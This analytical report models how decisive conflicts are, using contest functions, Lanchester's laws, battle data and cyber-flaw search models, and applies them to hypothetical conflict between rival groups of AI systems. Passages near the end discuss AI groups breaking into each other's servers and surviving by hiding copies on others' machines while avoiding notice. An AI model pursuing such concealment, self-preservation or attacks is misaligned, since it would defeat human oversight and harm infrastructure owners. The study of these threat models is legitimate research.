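The most common objection to the difference form is that it responds badly to changes of scale. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) quotes a passage from 2000 in which Hirshleifer raised the objection himself. Under the difference form, 1,000 soldiers against 999 have the same odds as 3 against 2, although any reasonable allowance for luck would give the smaller army a better chance in the first case.

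This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply a value of k from a small conflict to a large one. If two groups of AI systems each grew a hundredfold and k stayed the same, a lead that had barely mattered would become decisive. The problem matters less within a single conflict of roughly constant size, where one could in principle estimate k from results.

Economists have proposed several formulas that avoid this problem. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages use the difference between the logarithms of the two efforts, which depends only on their ratio. In the simplest two-sided version, a side is certain to win once it commits about 2.7 times as much as its rival, and a side that commits nothing gets nothing. Alcalde and Dahm (2007), in *Tullock and Hirshleifer*, propose a "serial contest" that uses both relative efforts and absolute differences. Beviá and Corchón (2015), in *Relative difference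 contest success function*, propose a formula that divides the prize according to the relative difference in effort. In its pure-strategy equilibrium, both sides fight.

Contests in which multiplying both efforts by the same number never changes the result cannot produce certain surrender. Against a rival that makes no effort, one unit of effort wins as much as a thousand. The stronger side could always halve its effort without winning less, so it has no best positive effort, and no equilibrium can have one side fighting while the other stays out.

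Removing the effect of scale can also conflict with Hirshleifer's military argument that extra force is most effective when forces are equal. Ewerhart proves that no smooth formula can have this property if it treats both sides alike and does not depend on scale. Alcalde and Dahm's formula has the property but is not smooth. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of compromises between the ratio form's condition, that multiplying both efforts by the same number changes nothing, and the difference form's condition, that adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

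### Surrender in a ratio form with a head start

A less drastic change is to keep the ratio form and give each side a head start, b, that it has without making any effort:

p1 = (b + F1^m) / (2b + F1^m + F2^m)

Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a more general version of this formula for three or more contestants. Full independence from scale rules out a head start, meaning an advantage that doesn't come from effort. Yu allows one by requiring only that scale not affect the relative influence that two contestants' efforts have on each other's chances.

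In a two-sided contest, a head start is enough to make surrender possible again. Suppose m = 1 and b = 25, and the prize is again worth 400 to the stronger side and 100 to the weaker. If the weaker side commits nothing, its rival's best effort is 50 units. Including each side's head start of 25, the rival then has 75 of the 100 units that count towards the result. The first unit of resistance would be worth only 0.75 to the weaker side, so it surrenders and keeps 25% of the prize. Without the head start, it would commit 16 units and win 20% of the time.

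Surrender therefore requires that the loser keep something worth more to it than fighting, whether or not success depends on the difference in force. In the ordinary ratio form, the loser keeps nothing, so surrender can never be certain. But a refuge that works like a head start could make surrender worthwhile even in a conflict that otherwise follows the ratio form.

However, the weaker side surrenders only if the refuge is large enough relative to the prize. If the prize were worth a hundred times as much to both sides and b stayed at 25, a stronger side that expected no resistance would commit 950 units. Surrender would then leave the weaker side with only 2.5% of the prize, so it would fight instead.

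## What makes a conflict more or less decisive

Most of the thresholds so far lie between m = 1 and m = 3, but m is an assumed value in these models. To judge whether a real conflict is above or below a threshold, we need to know what determines m. It depends in large part on how much luck there is in each fight and how separate fights combine into an overall result.

### Luck as a multiplier

Suppose each side's performance is its effort, F, multiplied by a random factor, θ, which stands for luck. Side 1 wins if θ1 × F1 is larger than θ2 × F2. The less the random factors vary, the more decisive the conflict is.

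Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, found the distribution of luck that produces the ratio form. Jia calls it the inverse exponential distribution. The chance that a random factor θ is at most z is exp(−z^(−m)), where m is the same m as in the ratio form.

In the proof, the best of N independent draws from this distribution is at most z with probability exp(−N × z^(−m)). Multiplying a single draw by F changes the probability to exp(−F^m × z^(−m)), which is the same expression with N = F^m. A side with effort F therefore performs exactly like a side that makes F^m attempts and keeps the best one. Every attempt by either side is equally likely to be the best overall, so side 1 wins with probability F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m). At m = 2, a side with twice its rival's effort has the equivalent of four attempts to its rival's one and wins 80% of the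 time. Jia and Skaperdas credit Fu and Lu with interpreting m in terms of attempts.

Some research races fit this description directly. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model in which firms pay for separate trials and the firm with the best idea wins a patent. Twice the spending buys twice the trials, so m = 1. m would be higher only if the number of useful trials grew faster than spending, perhaps because each trial makes the next one cheaper. *A Threshold Interpretation of the Ratio-Form Contest Success Function* generalizes a similar result for patent races and derives the ratio form as the limit of a contest with several rounds.

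One can also read m as a statement about how large a part luck plays. The ratio of the two random factors measures how much luck favours one side, and Jia's distribution implies the following:

| m | In half of all fights, luck favours one side by more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 |

If luck adds to effort instead of multiplying it, a similar argument leads to the difference form. That form handles changes of scale badly because the amount of luck stays the same however large the two forces are, so doubling both forces makes the stronger side more likely to win. The choice between the two formulas therefore depends partly on whether luck grows with the size of the conflict.

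Whether something counts as luck depends on what the sides know when they choose their efforts. Rifle jams are noise, and lower m, if nobody knows whose rifles will jam. But if both sides know that one army's rifles jam less often, that army has an advantage in skill that both can plan around. Better information about relative strength can therefore make a conflict more decisive even if the weapons stay the same.

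A fight can also end without a winner. Jia and colleagues describe an extension in which a side wins only if it outperforms its rival by some margin. If m = 1 and a side must perform at least twice as well as its rival to win, a side with twice its rival's effort wins 50% of the time instead of 67%. Its rival wins 20% of the time, and the other 30% of fights are draws. If the weaker side only needs to avoid defeat, its chance of success rises from 33% to 50%.

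### Many battles for one prize

A war usually consists of more than one battle. Suppose m = 1 in each battle and one side commits 1.5 times as much effort as its rival, so it wins each battle with probability 0.6. If the battles are independent and the side that wins most of them takes everything, the stronger side wins about 75% of wars with 11 battles and 98% of wars with 101. This happens because luck tends to even out over many battles, while the stronger side has the same advantage in each one.

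When the sides are nearly equal, n battles have about the same effect as one battle with m multiplied by 0.8√n. Eleven battles with m = 1 are therefore similar to one battle with m = 2.7, and 101 battles with m = 1 are similar to one with m = 8.

This effect depends on the battles counting toward a single prize. If 101 battles each decide who gets one piece of territory, the stronger side in the example ends up with about 60% of the territory. Adding more battles makes that share more predictable but doesn't increase it, so a weaker side is much safer when each battle puts only one piece at stake.

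The battles also have to be independent. Bad weather, a broken cipher or a flaw in standard equipment can affect every battle at once. Suppose luck in each battle is normally distributed and one tenth of its variance comes from a cause common to all the battles. The stronger side still wins 60% of single battles, but its chance of winning most of them cannot rise above about 79%, however many there are. Copies of one AI system fighting as a group might be especially exposed to shared failures, since they would have many of the same weaknesses.

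Having many battles can also discourage the weaker side from fighting. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two sides that fight n Tullock battles at the same time, with a prize that depends on how many battles each side wins. For odd n, they prove that both sides are certain to fight if m in each battle is at most:

2/(n + 1)

The limit is 0.5 for three battles, 0.17 for 11 and 0.02 for 101. For an even number of battles n, it is 2/n, and if the prize rule can favour a named side, it is 1/n. Up to these limits, the result holds for any difference in the sides' costs and any prize rule that gives some reward for winning more battles.

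The formula follows because a very weak side has to win (n + 1)/2 battles for a majority, so its chance of a majority is roughly proportional to its chance of winning one battle, raised to the power (n + 1)/2. This has the same effect as multiplying m by (n + 1)/2. In a single contest between very unequal sides, the weaker side begins to drop out at m = 1, so with n battles the threshold is m = 2/(n + 1).

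Fan and colleagues assume that the battles are independent, that each side's cost per unit of effort is constant, and that neither side has a fixed budget. Two groups of AI systems that had to split a fixed amount of computing power among many fights would violate the last assumption. The limit is also a worst-case guarantee. Fan and colleagues show that above it, a majority rule has no pure-strategy equilibrium if the two sides' costs are unequal enough, but other rules may still have one. If the prize is divided in proportion to the number of battles won, both sides are certain to fight up to m = 1, however many battles there are.

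### Lanchester's laws

The ratio form describes who wins but not how the fighting unfolds. Frederick Lanchester's equations, written during the First World War, describe how two armies wear each other down.

Let A and B be the numbers of fighters on the two sides. Let a and b be their quality, meaning how many enemies each fighter can put out of action in a given time. If everyone can fire at the enemy, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

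dA/dt = −b × B and dB/dt = −a × A

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes over time. Dividing one equation by the other gives a × A × dA = b × B × dB. Adding up these small changes over the battle shows that the following quantity stays constant:

a × A² − b × B²

This is the square law. If the quantity is positive at the start, side B runs out of fighters first. Suppose 200 fighters meet 100 of equal quality, so that a = b = 1. The quantity is 40,000 − 10,000 = 30,000, so when the smaller force is gone, the larger one still has √30,000, or about 173 fighters, which is 87% of its original number. The smaller force would need four times the quality to fight to a draw, because having half the numbers divides its fighting strength by four.

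The linear law applies when fighters can't concentrate their fire. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, gives the example of guerrilla warfare, where the targets may be hidden. A side's losses then also depend on how many of its own fighters there are to hit:

dA/dt = −b × A × B and dB/dt = −a × A × B

Dividing one of these equations by the other shows that a × A − b × B stays constant. A force of 200 now has only 100 left after eliminating a force of 100 of equal quality, and the smaller force needs only twice the quality to match the larger one.

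| Lead in numbers, equal quality | Winner's remaining strength, linear law | Winner's remaining strength, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 9% | 42% |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 10 to 1 | 90% | 99.5% |

Concentrating forces is a large advantage under the square law. A force of 200 could destroy three separate forces of 100, one after another, and fight a fourth to a draw. Under the linear law, it would be used up after the second. A smaller side can also benefit from concentration if it can fight a larger enemy one part at a time.

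Under either of Lanchester's laws, the side that is stronger after adjusting for quality is certain to win, however small its lead. Hirshleifer therefore called Lanchester's formula the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity, so the square in the square law does not mean that m = 2. The two laws differ in how much greater numbers add to a side's strength and in how much of the winning force survives.

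Hwang thinks Hirshleifer's remark may be misleading, because Lanchester's equations only approximate a random process. The approximation is good when armies are large and unevenly matched. If the square law holds on average but each hit comes at random, an original calculation shows that 11 fighters beat 10 of equal quality about 65% of the time, 110 beat 100 about 88% of the time, and 1,100 beat 1,000 more than 99.9% of the time. The larger side has a 10% lead in every case, but random hits average out in a large battle, much as separate battles average out in a long war.

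### Estimates from real battles

Researchers testing Lanchester's laws have mostly studied how losses build up. Hwang cites Engel (1954) and Samz (1972), who found support for the laws in combat data from Iwo Jima, where American forces fought a Japanese garrison in 1945. But one battle can't show how often the stronger side wins. Researchers have also applied the laws to fights between ants, and Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons argue that the linear and square laws tend to be mixed in practice.

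Hwang estimated m from battle results. The larger data set covers 315 battles in what Hwang calls seventeenth-century European wars, although many took place after 1700, including those of the War of the Spanish Succession. Measuring effort by the number of men on each side, Hwang found m = 0.70, or 0.80 when each battle is counted once as a win and once as a loss. For 188 observations from the Second World War, the estimate is 3.42.

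The two wars differ in how their data measure effort, as well as in their weapons. The data for the Second World War compare the two sides' "combat power" rather than their head counts. If combat power captures differences in quality that a head count misses, some of what looks like luck in the older battles would appear as strength in the later ones. The estimates therefore suggest that m depends heavily on how one measures effort, and they don't show that m rose fivefold in two centuries. A value of m from one study can't simply be applied to a conflict where effort means something else.

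Hwang also tested whether the ratio form or the difference form fits better, using a formula that includes both as limiting cases. Its parameter ρ determines how luck grows with the size of the armies. Luck stays the same size at ρ = 0, which is the difference form, and grows in proportion to the armies at ρ = 1, which is the ratio form. For the European battles, Hwang estimated ρ at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22, which favours the ratio form. (A version of this work appeared as Hwang (2012), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*.)

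If luck in these battles came only from separate random hits, it would grow with the square root of army size, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5. The estimate above is nearly three standard errors higher than that. The luck therefore probably came largely from causes that affected whole armies, such as weather or a commander's mistakes, so larger battles were not much more predictable than small ones.

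In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) estimated how much different advantages helped the attacker in battles from 1600 to 1973. According to Jia and Skaperdas, better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better intelligence by 26. Numbers had a much smaller effect. Increasing the attacker's force from twice the defender's size to three times added only about 5 points, which corresponds very roughly to a decisiveness parameter of m = 0.5.

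*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) examines the effect of revenue rather than troop numbers in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the state with more tax revenue won less than half of the time, although some battles were draws, so the poorer state didn't necessarily win more often. A larger lead in revenue didn't help. After 1650, the richer state won more often than its opponent, and its chance of winning rose with its lead in revenue. Gennaioli and Voth attribute the change to the "military revolution", when expensive fortifications and standing armies made money more important in war.

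Their statistical estimates, which cover fewer battles, can be converted approximately into values of m:

| Source | Battles | Measure of strength | Estimated m | Chance of winning with a 2-to-1 lead at this m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | 315 in early modern Europe | Number of men | 0.70 | 62% |
| Hwang | 188 observations from the Second World War | Combat power | 3.42 | 91% |
| Gennaioli and Voth | 257 in Europe, 1500–1800 | Tax revenue | about 0.7 | 62% |
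| Gennaioli and Voth | 215 of these, after 1650 | Tax revenue | about 1.0 | 67% |

The change in 1650 is less certain than it looks, because only 38 of the battles behind these estimates were fought before then. The estimates also rely on tax revenue, which measures what a state could have spent, whereas m in the ratio form applies to the effort it actually committed. If poorer states put a larger share of their revenue into fighting, as the paradox of power predicts, their extra effort would offset some of the advantage of being rich, and m would be higher than these figures suggest.

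A state can also fall behind without losing many battles. Gennaioli and Voth's model predicts that when money becomes important in war, internally divided states stop trying to build stronger tax systems because the effort is no longer worth the cost. Poland's revenue was about half of England's in 1500 and 5% of it by 1780, and its neighbours eventually divided up the whole country.

### Battles that never happened

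The most serious problem with all these estimates is that battles usually happen only when both sides choose to fight. A commander who expects to lose can often retreat or surrender, so the most lopsided contests may never enter the data.

Suppose a small army faces an enemy twice its size and fights only on ground that doubles its own strength. Its battles are then even, and it wins half of them. A researcher who counts only soldiers would conclude that army size makes no difference and estimate m at zero, even if the larger army would have won almost every battle on open ground.

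The choice to fight also depends on m. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, when money hardly affects who wins, the poorer ruler has more reason to attack, because an attack has a fair chance of capturing a richer territory. When money strongly affects the outcome, the richer ruler attacks. Battles before and after 1650 may therefore differ in who started them as well as in how they were fought.

Other problems bias the estimates in different directions. Errors in recorded army sizes tend to make m look lower than it is. Jia and Skaperdas point out that how a battle is going can also change how much each side commits, since a side clearly winning may hold back its reserves and one clearly losing may give up. They expect this to be a bigger problem in small battles than in large ones.

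Hindsight could make some advantages look more important than they were. The historians who rated morale and leadership in one widely used set of battle data knew who had won, and may have rated the winners higher because of it. Reiter and Stam argue that this bias was not severe, because only a few of the rated factors were strongly related to victory. But the possible bias is still a reason to be careful with Rotte and Schmidt's large figure for leadership.

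The estimates of m based on numbers of men are probably too low, at least for conflicts in which the weaker side can't avoid battle. A group of AI systems that can't retreat or hide may therefore face a much higher m than the historical record suggests.

Even if the estimates are accurate, they don't show whether a war would be above or below the main thresholds. The usual 95% range for the European battles is about 0.5 to 0.9, entirely below the threshold of 1 for fights over productive resources. The range for the Second World War is about 2.1 to 4.7, which includes the threshold of 3 above which a richer side can extend its lead in the additive shared-output model. The estimates are also for battles, and a war can be more decisive than its battles. If the side that wins most of 11 independent battles takes everything, an m of 0.7 in each battle is equivalent to an m of 1.9 for the whole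 war when the sides are nearly equal.

### Levers for judging real conflicts

Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat a defender's advantage, like an advantage in skill, as a separate weight in the formula that leaves m unchanged. Suppose a defender wins 80% of the time when both sides exert equal effort. To reach even odds, the attacker needs 4 times the defender's effort at m = 1, 2 times at m = 2, and 1.4 times at m = 4. This kind of advantage therefore gives less protection against a larger attacker when the conflict is more decisive.

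These are the main things to look for in a real conflict:

- Reliable weapons and accurate information about relative strength raise m because they leave less to luck.
- Many independent battles for one prize raise m. Shared causes of failure limit this effect, and giving each battle its own prize removes it.
- Larger engagements are more decisive if luck comes from many separate events, but not if it affects a whole force at once.
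- When extra effort brings more than a proportional increase in useful attempts, m is above 1.
- Being able to concentrate a whole force on one target makes a lead in numbers more valuable and leaves the winner with more of its strength. Hiding and spreading out have the opposite effect.
- If a side needs a clear margin to win, more fights end in draws and the weaker side is more likely to survive.
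- Refuges protect the loser and captured resources strengthen the winner, so both affect how high m has to be to eliminate the weaker side.

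## Decisiveness in cyber conflict between AI systems

The two groups of AI systems from the earlier example have two thirds and one third of the world's computing power. If each commits the same fraction of its computing power to breaking into the other's servers, the larger group puts in twice as much effort. The more decisive the conflict is, the closer this lead comes to guaranteeing a win.

Writers on cyber conflict ask whether attack is easier than defence more often than they ask how decisive an advantage in size is. The answer to the first question doesn't determine whether the larger group would eliminate the smaller one. When attack is easy for everyone, the smaller group can also break into the larger one's servers, so easy attacks may even help it.

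### More investment helps attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) what happens to the balance between attack and defence when both sides spend more. Their cyber model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. The software has N flaws. The attacker expects to find A of them and the defender D, and they search independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. Until one side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is:

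A × (N − D) / N

If software has 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defender has not found. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

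The model leaves out new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence has the advantage in the long run if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

The outcome also depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover what defenders have found, and the most sophisticated study Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported this but did not settle it. Highly optimized search tools might find the same flaws more often than people do. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that more overlap would favour the defender.

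### When both sides attack and defend

In a conflict between two groups of AI systems, each group would be attacker and defender at once. An original calculation extends the model to this case. Both groups run the same software, search it independently for flaws, and fix only their own machines. Each unit of effort turns up one of the N flaws at random, possibly one that the group already knows, so a group that commits F units misses any given flaw with probability exp(−F/N). A flaw is usable if only one group knows about it. The richer group's number of usable flaws, divided by the poorer group's, is then:

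(exp(F1/N) − 1) / (exp(F2/N) − 1)

When both efforts are small, this is close to F1/F2, the ratio form with m = 1. When both are large, it is close to exp((F1 − F2)/N), the difference form with k = 1/N. The table shows how the odds change when the software has 100 flaws and the richer group always commits twice as much effort. The last column gives the m at which a 2-to-1 lead would produce the same odds, if success is proportional to usable flaws.

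| Efforts | Richer group's usable flaws | Poorer group's usable flaws | Ratio | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 and 50 | 38 | 14 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 200 and 100 | 32 | 9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 400 and 200 | 13 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| 800 and 400 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 56 | 5.8 |

The same lead becomes more decisive as both groups search more thoroughly, even though attacking becomes harder for both. In the last row, the richer group has at least one usable flaw 84% of the time and the poorer group 3% of the time. If both double their efforts again, the richer group has one only 3% of the time, and the usual result is a stalemate. A lead in computing power is therefore most dangerous when the search has gone far enough to leave the poorer group without a usable flaw, but not the richer one.

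A lead is even more decisive when both groups find the same flaws. Suppose they find flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest, and the richer group has found 110 while the poorer has found 100. The richer group can use the 10 that the poorer hasn't found, while the poorer has none it can use. Any lead is then enough to disarm the rival, as in an all-pay auction. Groups that run similar models might come close to this, because they would tend to find the same flaws in a similar order.

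Outsiders who find flaws and publish fixes protect both groups. If they remove half of all flaws at random, each group loses half of its usable flaws, and the ratio between the two groups' totals stays the same. The poorer group becomes safer but has fewer ways to strike back.

### Slow repairs

The calculation assumes that a group fixes its machines as soon as it finds a flaw. Real repairs take time, and an attacker can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

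Suppose the richer group takes six months on average to find a particular flaw, the poorer group takes a year, and each needs another month to install a fix. If each group's chance of finding the flaw is constant from day to day, the richer group finds it while its rival is still exposed 72% of the time, and the poorer group does so 39% of the time. If AI makes both groups search ten times as fast but installing a fix still takes a month, these figures rise to 94% and 71%. If both search a hundred times as fast, both figures are close to 100%.

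Finding flaws faster while repairs remain slow helps attackers, but it also reduces the richer group's advantage, because each group can break into the other. Striking first then matters more, especially if the victim loses the machines it would need to retaliate. With a 2-to-1 resource lead and m = 1, the richer group finds the flaw first two thirds of the time.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw it repairs. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild* reports that in July 2026, attackers worked out a flaw in the website software WordPress within hours after its fix was released. ELLIO, a security company that runs decoy servers, recorded mass attacks less than 48 hours after the release.

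A group of AI systems that administers its own servers might install fixes within minutes. The group that serves people could be slower, because it would also have to protect hospitals, small companies and others who update their machines late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on "trailing-edge" organizations (those that lag behind in security), points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

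*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models both discovery and repair, and lets the defender choose how much to spend on each kind of protection. In some cases, the defender does best by spending just enough to deter the attacker altogether. The model's parameters are illustrative rather than drawn from data on real attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question, since tools that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

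### Shared software and copied attacks

Once a group has developed an attack, copying it takes almost no effort. If all of its rival's machines run the same software, one flaw may make all of them vulnerable. This makes each discovery more consequential, but it doesn't necessarily make a lead in computing power a more reliable advantage.

Suppose m = 1 in the race to find a flaw and the richer group again has twice the effort. If one flaw gives access to every system, the richer group wins everything two thirds of the time and the poorer group does so one third of the time. If each group instead divides its machines equally among ten unrelated systems, each with its own race, the poorer group loses all ten only 2% of the time. Uniform software therefore makes elimination much more likely for both groups. Varied software protects the weaker group as long as each system is a separate prize,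 but many independent contests for a single prize would favour the stronger group.

In October 2026, PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, provided a test of how far one flaw can spread. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to help turn such bugs into working attacks, known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation spent months getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before releasing them publicly on October 21.

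According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, the internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by the next day. Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to succeed much faster than they did.

Few of the attempts worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded 209,276 attempts on the security company's sensors by October 28 and confirmed two successes, about one in 100,000. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread break-ins as of October 26, although one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers set up to be easy targets.

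Attackers who prepared carefully did better. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign reported by the security company Dream. The attackers narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240, tailored their attack to one firewall platform, and broke into 24 machines. Although all the servers ran PHP, variation between them had made a simple copied attack unreliable, and overcoming that variation took skill and preparation.

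PHP2Shell is only weak evidence that a conflict between AI systems would go as well for defenders. Calif told the PHP Foundation what it had found, whereas a hostile group would have kept the flaws secret. The protection was also incomplete, since nearly 30 million servers had not installed the fixes two weeks after the release, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same line of attack. One security firm told SC Media UK's sources that it had an unreleased version of the original attack that worked on ordinary server configurations, so a more capable attacker might also have made that attack reliable.

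Amazon saw some attacks before the public release. Whittaker suggests that the attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. If they found them independently, the overlap between searchers may already be larger than Rescorla thought. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

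### What more computing power buys

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, sometimes using a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes results on a range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

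If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one succeeds 83% of the time with five attempts and 97% of the time with ten. Doubling the attempts adds little because five would probably be enough. If each attempt has only a 1% chance, at least one succeeds 10% of the time with ten attempts and 18% of the time with twenty. Extra computing power, which allows more attempts, therefore matters more against harder targets, although the gain is still slightly less than proportional.

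A group with more computing power can also run longer attempts. AISI measures the length of an attempt in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It gave models up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thought their performance would probably improve with more. Recent models benefited most from larger budgets, so a group with both better models and more computing power may gain more than the sum of what each advantage would provide alone.

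More attempts don't help a model that can't do the task at all. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results on AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. In a contest, a jump in capability like this would act as a skill advantage, and such an advantage can defeat the weaker side even at low m.

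A group that uses its extra computing power for research may reach such a jump first. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a group six months ahead of its rival could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

The lead is much larger when models can use more tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, later AISI results show task length doubling every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens per task, compared with every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. If it doubles every 45 days, a six-month lead means tasks about 16 times as long. These trends are based on few long tasks, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of the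 tasks.

All these tests measure one side's effort against a target that the other side isn't trying to improve. They show that computing power helps an attacker, but they can't show how much of that advantage a defender could offset by using more computing power too.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over every machine on an undefended network. When an AI defender was active, the attacker's success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario. Tests without active defenders may therefore greatly exaggerate how easily one group of AI systems could overrun another.

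*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes live contests in which AI agents attack each other's systems and defend their own. When defenders had to keep their services running to count as successful, the contests showed no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. The paper challenges the common argument that AI favours attackers because they need only one working attack, can easily try again, and don't have to keep a service running while they repair it. The result is some evidence against a large advantage for attackers, though a test with too few contests can miss a real difference.

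Both studies compare attack with defence, but estimating m would require contests between sides that commit different amounts of computing power. None of the studies discussed here appears to estimate m for cyber conflict between AI systems, so for now any judgement has to rest on mechanisms. These suggest an m of about 1 when the sides race to find one flaw, and possibly well above 3 when both search the same software thoroughly or their discoveries overlap. At m = 1, a side with a 2-to-1 lead is far from certain to win. A long campaign could be more decisive, because captured machines add to the winner's capacity for the next attack.

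### Surviving through hidden copies

Taking control of a rival's main servers doesn't eliminate the rival if copies of its systems survive elsewhere. Suppose the winner has a 90% chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others. If there are 20 copies, it finds all of them 12% of the time. If there are 50, it finds all of them only 0.5% of the time, although it finds 45 on average.

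But the searches may not be independent. Copies of one system might choose similar hiding places or make the same mistakes, so a method that finds one could find most of the others. Varied hiding places would protect the group for the same reason that varied software does.

A copy also needs hardware to do anything. A copy stored offline is safe from network attacks, but it can't work, fight or earn money until somebody runs it. A copy running on somebody else's machines can act, but the more computing power it uses, the more likely the owner is to notice. Hidden copies may therefore save a group from extinction while leaving it with almost no share of the world's computing power.

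The group that serves people has a different way to survive. Its operators can openly keep offline backups and restore them to clean machines, as long as they still control enough chips to run them. Without those chips, the group's software survives in the backups but can't run.

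## Decisiveness in economic competition between AI systems

A group of AI systems can fall behind without being attacked if its rival earns more money, buys more chips and makes faster progress in research. Suppose the two groups with two thirds and one third of the world's computing power compete only in these ways. The larger group could reduce the smaller one's share by growing faster, without taking anything the smaller group already has. It could also take chips, customers or electricity that the smaller group has or would otherwise get. Decisiveness (m) applies only to this taking, because the models describe contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

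### Bidding for a limited supply of chips

Ordinary markets can contain contests. Demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a chip that one group buys is a chip its rival can't have. Suppose the year's supply is fixed and the price rises until the two groups' spending just covers it. Group 1's share of the chips is then:

spending 1 / (spending 1 + spending 2)

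This is the ratio form with m = 1, which is also the threshold for extinction in fights over productive resources. If earnings are proportional to computing power and both groups spend the same fraction of them on chips, a 2-to-1 lead stays at 2 to 1. If earnings rise with computing power to the power 1.2, the lead is raised to the power 1.2 each year, so a 2-to-1 lead becomes 5.6 to 1 after five years and 73 to 1 after ten. With a power of 0.8, it shrinks to less than 1.3 to 1 after five years. These figures are this report's own calculation and assume that both groups replace all their chips every year. If chips lasted longer, the lead would change more slowly but in the same direction.

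It is hard to say which power is realistic. A group has to discover a better training method only once and can then use it on every chip it owns, which favours the larger group. But a group will usually serve its best-paying customers first, so each extra chip earns less than the one before.

The larger group can also absorb the smaller one by buying it. If the larger group earns three times as much from each chip, it can offer far more for the smaller group's chips than they would earn if they weren't sold. Such a sale benefits the owners of the chips but not the AI systems that ran on them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 lost most of its computing power through a sale, although the government forced that sale.

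### Growth that speeds up with size

If two sides grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. If their constant rates differ, the ratio changes slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. If two companies started with equal spending and kept up those rates, the faster-growing one would be spending 4.2 times as much as the other after five years.

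The ratio changes much faster when growth speeds up with size, as in this formula:

dR/dt = R^1.2

Here R is a side's resources and dR/dt is the rate at which they grow. With an exponent of 1, both sides grow at the same percentage rate. With an exponent of 1.2, the percentage rate is 55% higher for a side with 9 units than for a side with 1 unit, and this difference increases as the gap in resources widens.

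| Time | Smaller side's resources | Lead, starting at 9 to 1 | Lead, starting at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 19 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 13 | 89 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 59,000 | 7.1 |

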